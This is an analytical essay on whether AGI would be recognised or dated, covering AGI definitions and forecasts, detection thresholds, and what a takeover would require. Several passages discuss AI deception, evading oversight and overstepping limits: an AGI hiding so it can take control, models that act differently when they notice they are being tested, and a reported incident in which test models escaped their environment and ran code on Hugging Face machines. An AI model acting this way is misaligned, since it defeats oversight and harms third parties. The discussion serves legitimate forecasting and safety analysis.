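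That last suggestion is hard to refute, since we would expect to find no evidence of a hidden machine even if one existed. It is less troubling if we define AGI by performance. If a system could do nearly all mental work as well as people, they would notice as soon as they gave it varied work, even if nobody had meant to build it. Self-awareness that didn't affect what a system did could go unnoticed forever, but it wouldn't affect whether the system took over.

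A deliberate project can also produce AGI unexpectedly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they might reach AGI with a model they had expected to be a modest improvement on the last one. They would recognise it only if their tests were good enough.

### What silence is worth

If the builders of AGI would probably recognise it and say so, the lack of an announcement is evidence that nobody has built it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI already exists, before considering whether anyone has announced it. Suppose also that builders have a 90% chance of recognising and announcing AGI, and that nobody ever announces it falsely. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 100 would have AGI, and builders would announce it in 90 of them. That leaves 910 worlds without an announcement, 10 with AGI and 900 without it. The lack of an announcement therefore lowers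 the chance that AGI exists from 10% to about 1.1%.

If recognition is only 50% likely, AGI exists in 50 of 950 silent worlds, and the chance falls to 5.3%. If recognition is 10% likely, the chance barely moves, to 9.1%. Writing p for the chance before considering the silence and r for the chance of recognition and announcement, the general rule is

chance that AGI exists, given silence = p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr)

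People do announce AGI falsely, or at least prematurely in most experts' view. Suppose somebody makes a false announcement in 10% of the worlds without AGI. With recognition at 90%, there are 90 true announcements and 90 false ones, so an announcement raises the chance that AGI exists only to 50%. Silence is still almost as informative as it was without false announcements, leaving a 1.2% chance that AGI exists. A forecaster who wants to learn from announcements therefore has to decide whose announcements count.

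The calculation also assumes that every AGI is equally easy to recognise. Suppose instead that in 80 of the 100 worlds with AGI, the system does not hide and its builders announce it 90% of the time, while in the other 20 it hides so well that they announce it only 10% of the time. The worlds without an announcement then include 8 with an open AGI, 18 with a hidden one and 900 with none. The lack of an announcement lowers the chance of an open AGI from 8% to 0.9%, but the chance of a hidden one only from 2% to 1.9%. An AGI that intended to take control would have a strong reason to hide, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence against the kind of AGI that matters most in a Skynet scenario.

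Davidson's estimate, which is based on the years of failure to build AGI, also assumes that people would recognise AGI if they built it. If they could build it without noticing, some of those years might not have been failures.

Recognising an achievement when it happens gives no advance warning of it. Someone who rolls a die until it lands on six will recognise the six immediately, but before every roll, including the last, they should expect to need six more. A year without an announcement similarly makes it less likely that AGI exists today, but doesn't show whether it will exist next month. Anyone hoping to prevent a takeover would need time between recognition and attack, and in the *Terminator* story there is hardly any.

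### Builders, experts and the public

Builders, outside experts and the public are not equally likely to recognise an achievement, and they can learn of it years apart. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly drew the last control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Fermi knew that the neutron count would keep rising if the pile could sustain a chain reaction, and would otherwise rise and then level off. It kept rising, and the people in the room knew that they had succeeded. The head of the laboratory telephoned the news in code to Washington's scientific leadership. Most physicists outside the project, and nearly everyone else, learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima, 32 months later.

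By 1943 the Americans had achieved a nuclear chain reaction but had not announced it, so a physicist who took their silence as evidence that they had not achieved one would have been wrong. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He could infer this from their silence because he knew how much they normally published.

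The Wright brothers, by contrast, told people what they had done, and few believed them. They made four flights on December 17, 1903, the longest covering 852 feet, and by October 1905 Wilbur could stay in the air for more than half an hour. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain, publicised their work in Europe, but eminent scientists were still calling such flight impossible four years after the first flights. In January 1908 Henri Farman won a prize in France for flying a circular kilometre, which the Wrights had first done in 1904. Most European experts accepted the brothers' claims only that August, when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans. The sceptics had some reason for doubt, because the brothers had stopped flying for more than two years and refused to show their machine until they had a buyer.

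Both cases support the claim that builders recognise their own success, since the builders knew at once that they had succeeded. The cases give much less reason to expect outsiders to hear of a success or believe it, so a forecaster who relies on the absence of public reports should use a lower r than one with contacts inside the project. They also show how little warning builders may have. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he achieved one.

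Fermi and the Wrights could be sure because they had simple physical tests. People still argue about who flew first, though. Historians usually require a flight to be sustained, powered and controlled, which favours the Wrights. Many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, whose flights of 60 and 220 metres in 1906 were fully documented, and in 2013 the Connecticut legislature sided with Gustave Whitehead, who claimed to have flown in 1901. There would be far more room for such disputes about AGI.

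### "No fire alarm"

Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI is about whether people will agree that AGI is close before it arrives. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. The students tried to look calm while checking how the others were responding, so each of them saw people who looked calm.

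Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky argued that people leave when the bell rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they can walk out without looking foolish. He argued that no achievement in AI will give people this assurance, because when a machine passes a test that seemed to require general intelligence, people learn both that machines have improved and that the test was easier than they thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine can play chess very well without general intelligence.

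Yudkowsky also thought leading researchers were waiting for signs that would come too late. Some were waiting until they could see how to build AGI with their current tools, and others until their work stopped feeling difficult. But work at the frontier always feels difficult, because the easy problems have already been solved. He once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that no system would reach 80% or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the best result was then 50% to 60%. A few months later, a new system reached about 70%, which didn't disprove the prediction but left a much smaller margin than the panellist had probably expected.

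Since then, AI systems have passed several of the proposed warning signs without most people concluding that AGI was imminent, according to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*. Some people thought the release of ChatGPT came close to being an alarm, because it drew public attention to AI and greatly increased attention to AI safety.

Grace (2021) disputed Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work. People often ignore real fire alarms, and when they do respond, it may be because the bell carries some authority or gives cautious people an excuse to leave without seeming afraid. These effects can build up gradually. People came to worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons, and to act, without any single event making it acceptable to worry. Grace thought the more important problem was that people in groups hold back because others do, and that anyone who wanted an alarm for AI could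 try to build one.

Grace's examples are a good answer to the claim that people will never act without a fire alarm. They do not show that anyone will know how far away AGI is, and Yudkowsky also denied that anyone would. He made an exception for an AGI that is already running, so he could accept the whole argument that its builders would recognise it. He would point out that learning of AGI on the day it starts to run may be too late to prevent a takeover.

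### Standards for a detection

One way to build an alarm is to agree in advance what would count as a detection and who would check it. Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik, two AI researchers, proposed this in an essay published in Schneier, Sanders and colleagues' *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025). They modelled it on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. SETI researchers began by defining their target as narrowband radio signals that stand out from the natural background. An expert group checks any candidate against established criteria, such as whether it repeats, and several facilities examine it independently. Protocols for what happens next emphasise validation, openness and international cooperation.

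Begoli and Sadovnik wanted the same three things for AGI, namely a definition, a set of measurements and an agreed procedure to follow once it was achieved. They thought the measurements would be difficult. Intelligence tests could be a starting point, but they were designed for people, and a machine might score very highly on one while failing at much simpler tasks. It might also have abilities that no existing test covers. They complained that companies study the social effects and safety of AGI only as much as their leaders see fit, while universities lack the resources to do much.

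The comparison with SETI has two weaknesses. Astronomers know of no natural source of such narrow signals, so their criterion excludes most false alarms, but nobody has a comparable sign of general intelligence. Anyone with a suitable telescope can also check a signal from space, whereas only people with access to an AI model can test it. Begoli and Sadovnik acknowledged a third difference, that people will probably engineer AGI gradually, so detecting it might take years or decades.

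OpenAI and Microsoft set up a procedure for verifying AGI because their contract depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. That gave OpenAI a reason to declare success early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Journalists later reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, so the companies would not have to judge intelligence.

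In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and, if it came before the end of 2030, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The panel would have protected Microsoft against a false announcement, but it could not have detected an AGI that OpenAI had overlooked or kept quiet about, because its work began only when OpenAI made a declaration.

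The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or a panel, and Willison concluded that the clause is no longer in force. OpenAI said the change was for simplicity and predictability. The two companies had a great deal of money at stake, and they evidently found fixed dates more convenient than having to recognise AGI.

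### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a different kind of alarm, a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development. A company could meet it long before building AGI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold. It might build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it might "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

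The company's view of where it stood changed quickly in 2026:

- In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two.
- On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened to it in the past.
- On November 9, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.
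- On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. By then, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the reviewers calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. On November 6 Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public material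 that the threshold had been crossed.

This is about as favourable a case for recognition as we could hope for. Anthropic was watching for a specific event, had a numerical criterion and all the private data, and let outside experts examine much of it. It still could not say with confidence whether it had crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but a threshold has to be set somewhere, and METR's uncertainty about the speed-up was many times larger than that gap. But nobody who had studied the evidence thought the threshold was decades away, and disagreement over a few months is a great improvement on most forecasts of AGI.

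Because Anthropic counted the acceleration it expected, it also had some advance warning, which recognition normally doesn't provide. Benchmark results lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. But outsiders have to trust the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions had also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

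The threshold also did not work much like a fire alarm. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, only the passage in the filing to investors, where Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic's policy does include plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures to the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

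### What outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out. Companies can also use a model internally before anyone else can test it, so a search of released products could miss an AGI.

Outside reviewers can help, and they sometimes find fault with what they review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the sample and the wording of the questions made the results weak evidence. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

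But reviewers have worked on terms set by the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did neither, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. For the November assessment, METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed placing evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this as one of the principles for legislation.

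Better access would give outside experts more of the information the builders have, but it would not remove the builders' own doubts. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Tests may also mislead. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities, and notice more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can appear less capable or better behaved than it is. This weakens the strongest part of the case for recognition, because even builders who know exactly what they are looking for depend on their tests. Kinniment and colleagues' finding that abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve is a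 problem even when a model hides nothing.

Gradual progress would make the arrival of AGI hard to date, even for people with full access to the systems. Suppose that over six years AI systems reach human level at one kind of mental work after another, and that their builders notice every step. One expert might say AGI arrived in the second year, when the systems could do most office work, and another might say the sixth, when they could also run a research programme, though neither had missed anything. The calculation from silence would fail too, because it assumes that AGI either exists or does not. Fermi could name the afternoon he succeeded because a pile behaves differently above and below a critical size. Nobody has found a comparable threshold in the abilities of AI systems that marks where AGI begins.

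## Whether AGI has criteria that could date or certify it

Companies, academics and forecasters have published many definitions of AGI, some with numerical pass marks. There is no agreed account of AGI because these definitions conflict. The stricter ones supply a criterion, meaning a test that decides whether AGI has arrived. A criterion differs from a requirement because it can settle whether somebody has built AGI without showing how much work remains.

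Tests for AGI used to be partly physical. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that common definitions of AGI shrank to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The narrower definition brings the date of AGI forward without any progress in AI. It also makes AGI a poorer guide to a machine takeover, which might need the physical skills it leaves out.

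### Five definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An outsider applying this definition would have to decide which humans to compare with and how to measure "most". In an economy of 60 farmhands who earn $20,000 each and 40 programmers who earn $100,000 each, an AI that outperformed every programmer but no farmhand could do 77% of the work as measured by pay, but only 40% as measured by number of workers, so it would count as AGI only by the first measure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said in 2024 that people would probably disagree about even the year in which AGI arrived.

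Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023. An AI is Emerging if it is at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is Competent if it matches the median skilled adult, Expert at the 90th percentile, Virtuoso at the 99th and Superhuman if it beats everyone. They rated ChatGPT as Emerging. As Scientific American pointed out, they did not specify the tasks, how many of them a general system must handle, or how to measure the people it is compared with. Two careful examiners could therefore choose different tasks and put the same model on different levels.

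*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, supplies tasks for testing whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides thinking into ten abilities worth 10% each, including mathematics, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. The division is based on a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

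An outsider could repeat most of that scoring, but equal weights are hard to justify. A system that scores 90% could be slightly weak at everything, or perfect at nine abilities but unable to remember the previous day's work. Few employers would consider the two equivalent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea of general intelligence altogether, because mental abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, are flexible learners but poor long-term planners.

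Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs rules for settling its questions. Its stricter AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, and reach set scores on a broad exam and a programming test. Almost anyone could check the result. But a system that could run a large company would still fail if it couldn't assemble the model car.

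Precise rules can also go out of date. Metaculus's easier question refers to a standard for winning the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that last took place in 2019. The question also requires a good score on a school mathematics exam from a system that has seen fewer than ten such exams in training. Developers now train models on so much of the internet that they would struggle to show that a model had seen so few.

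The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most demanding of the five definitions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. This definition is roughly Google DeepMind's Expert level, with details added that DeepMind leaves out.

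Testing an AI in every such occupation would be an enormous job, so the institute instead asks when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. This makes the question possible to settle, but a forecaster then has to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Because the AI must be "commercially available", an AGI that a company kept for its own use would not count, even if it carried out a Skynet-style takeover.

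### One model, several results

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said AGI had arrived. But OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, as Android Authority noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

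Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold, so AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the goal and the rules. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. If somebody had declared in advance that 80% would count as AGI, people would still disagree about whether Astra qualified, because the answer would depend on which software was used.

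The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to the charter's wording. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. Astra succeeded on about 21% of the projects, according to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

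| Test or definition | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the standard software | 62.7% |
| Remote Labor Index | About 21% |
| OpenAI's charter | Disputed; Brockman thinks OpenAI has reached AGI |
| Google DeepMind's levels | At least Emerging; anything higher depends on the choice of tasks |
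| Hendrycks and co-authors | GPT-5, an earlier model, scored 57% |
| Metaculus's stricter rules | OpenAI's launch demonstrations took place on a computer and did not include the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not met, judging by the Remote Labor Index |

The mathematics score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last row is a fairly safe inference, because a model that matches an ordinary freelancer on a fifth of projects cannot beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job.

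### Whether AGI has already arrived

People had been announcing AGI for years before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University did so in 2023 because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. If generality is enough for a system to count as AGI, then AGI has existed for several years.

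Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks today's systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not have to read the whole internet and would learn better than people do from much less text. Bach is judging a model by how efficiently it learned, whereas Agüera y Arcas is judging it by the range of things it can do.

The policy writer Dean Ball made a more specific claim, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in January 2026, saying that people could do useful mental tasks that Opus 4.5 could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. That example is strong evidence against the claim that AI matches people at virtually all mental tasks. It is weaker evidence against Ball's claim, because OpenAI's definition covers only "most" valuable work, and a system could meet it without being able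 to run a vending machine profitably.

Her better argument was that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which would hold them back in most long projects. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories supports this, as does the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent had scored only 2.5% the month before Opus 4.5 came out. On the evidence of the time, Ball's claim was wrong unless "economically valuable work" meant something much narrower than it appears to. But Cotra did not think the dispute was worth having. She tries to avoid the term AGI, and proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone, meaning AI that could keep itself going if every human died.

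Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also answered no, because AI was superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. The choice of definition matters so much because of this unevenness. Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that AI could meet some definitions long before others, whereas if it had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met them all at about the same time. She lists serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, made while other people still thought it was a decade or more away.

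The Remote Labor Index shows how much easier it is to settle a forecast when the criterion is precise. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, the latter achieved by Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who bet in 2025 that no agent would pass 40% by the end of 2026 has lost, while the same bet at 50% is still open.

We can also project such a score very roughly. The odds of success on a project went from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a 27-fold rise in just over a year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would reach 90% around September 2027. Two measurements do not establish a trend, and the last projects may be much harder than the first, but we could tell whether the projection had failed.

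Passing 90% would still not certify AGI by most definitions, because the index covers only what one freelancer can deliver as files. That leaves out most work that depends on other people, as METR's tasks also do.

### How definitions move dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its demanding definition to ask AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, for forecasts about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

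Those dates assume that the event happens this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' estimates reach even odds in the late 2050s.

The same panel also forecast when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's measure. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The panel placed the two milestones about twenty years apart, although a reader could easily take either for "AI that can do a day's professional work". The narrower forecast was also quick to check. The experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR published a figure of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

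Small changes in wording can move dates even further. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Framing the same definition differently moved estimates by another ten to fifteen years.

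Even with a shared definition, however, people would not all agree on a date. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions. Every member of the panel had read the same definition of AGI, but they were still unsure what it would take, and the panel's own forecast has an interquartile range of 2039 to 2065.

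### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field that includes predictions for the following year. The October 2026 edition makes nine, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The last reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

Benaich is unusually willing to check his predictions. State of AI Report (2026) describes its forecasts as "falsifiable", and its public record since 2018 shows 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One of the misses shows why it helps to put numbers in a prediction. In 2025 Benaich predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents while advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion. A year later agents were shopping, with one company founder reporting about $1 billion in annual transactions, but Benaich marked the prediction wrong because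 he could not show that either threshold had been met.

In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) rates "AGI 2027" as the only one of nine predictions that is impossible to grade, because it has no definition. A year from now, one person could say that AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and neither could prove the other wrong.

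Lee is right about the prediction itself, though Benaich has described AGI before. In *2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese posting of the previous edition, Benaich (2025) acknowledged that the term has no agreed definition and used it for machines that could match people. If he still means that, we know roughly what he expects, but not which people or tasks he has in mind, or who would decide. AGI had already arrived by Brockman's standard five weeks before Benaich predicted it, but it is probably decades away by the panel's.

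An earlier prediction suggests what the grade might look like. In 2018 the report forecast that deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, would keep dominating the discussion without major alternatives. That forecast's grade was a partial hit, with the comment that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

In Benaich's defence, Lee suggests that the prediction may be more a declaration to mark the report's tenth year than a serious measurement. Leaving the definition blank might even be honest, since a strict definition gives a late date and a loose one lets people say that AGI is already here. But that would be a good reason to publish two or three dates, each with its own definition, rather than one date with no definition.

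The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the opposite prediction, that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which is no easier to grade on its own. But he also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list still leaves some room for argument. Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any".

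### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that the search for a better definition is a mistake. If AGI were as momentous as people suppose, they say, its arrival should be obvious. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor such immediate effects. A company could announce that it had built AGI by any definition it liked, and they think businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to act differently the next day.

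Narayanan and Kapoor give two main reasons. The first is economic. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new technology, however good it is, as they did with electrification. The second concerns danger, and rests on a distinction between a system's capability, which is what it can do, and its power, which is what it is in a position to do. People control much of that power through the access they give the system, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point in AI development beyond which humanity could not stay in control. They add that whether a system transforms the world depends on what people build around it after its release, so we can call it AGI only in retrospect.

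The economic argument is persuasive, but it applies to AI that people choose to adopt. An AI that seizes access does not have to wait for businesses to find a use for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, according to *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Hugging Face had not adopted these models or reorganised anything around them.

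The incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because how dangerous the models were depended heavily on their surroundings. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and about 700 agents joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. The same models might have done no harm with stricter safeguards, tasks they could complete and no route to the internet.

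Gradual progress in AI could still reach a critical point at which it overtakes human defences, and better defences could postpone that point. Suppose a river rises by one centimetre a day towards the top of a bank three metres above it. The town behind the bank begins to flood on day 300, even though the river is rising no faster than before. Adding half a metre to the bank would delay the flood by fifty days. Someone who measured only the river could not tell from that when the town would flood, or rule out a flood.

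Takeover is also defined by a threshold, because control is lasting only if people cannot win it back. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to doubt that this threshold coincides with AGI. An AI might gain enough power to take over while still failing at many ordinary jobs, or it might do every job well but never get the access it would need. If so, even a perfect test for AGI would not show that a takeover had occurred.

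OpenAI has already taken precautions based on a narrower threshold than AGI, without deciding whether the model in question, Astra, was AGI. It judged Astra to be its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests and was limiting the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

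## What a takeover would need beyond AGI

OpenAI could set a threshold for hacking because hacking is a fairly well-defined, testable skill. A takeover would require several skills, an inclination to use them and an opportunity, and nobody has worked out how much of each would be enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), experts disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, and at what level.

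Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that an AI might need: carrying out long plans on its own, deceiving people, working out what people believe and intend, understanding its own situation (including whether somebody is testing it), evading monitoring, persuading people to help it, and copying or adapting itself. They do not specify how much of each it would need, or claim that the list is complete. They add that agreeing on thresholds would not be enough, because capabilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands. An AI that is fairly good at both deception and hacking might be more dangerous than one that excels at only one of them.

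The opportunity for a takeover depends largely on the access people give an AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. A forecaster would therefore have to predict what companies and governments will decide as well as what AI will be able to do.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) had reached much the same conclusion in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary, which smaller skills make up each one, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether an AI would need to be able to copy itself. AI companies have set thresholds for some of these abilities, but they use different measures and do not frame the thresholds in terms of losing control. At the time, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was a model that could fully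 automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a model that had substantially accelerated AI development.

In 130 works, Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 described the result in enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ran from $30 billion to about $550 trillion, with human extinction at the top. They used the same damage figure for how severe an outcome is and for how hard it is to stop. That is reasonable for a blackout or a pandemic but not for a takeover, because an AI that gained permanent control while keeping the economy growing might do less measurable damage than a long power cut. They left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, which means their dollar figures measure how bad some disasters would be, not what a takeover would require.

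Despite these gaps, Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably lose control of AI eventually. They expect AI systems to gain enough ability and access to cause such a loss, after which an unwanted goal or a malfunction could trigger it. But a danger that persists every year may never happen if the yearly chance falls fast enough. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. If the chance starts at 1% and better safeguards cut it by a tenth every year, the chance that it ever happens is less than 10%. Whether society will probably lose control therefore depends on how quickly safeguards improve, and Stix and colleagues accept that good enough safeguards could hold the danger off indefinitely.

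### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Some researchers have studied human extinction, a more specific event than loss of control. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study of whether AI could exterminate humanity. His team hypothesised that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

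The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and setting fire to the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

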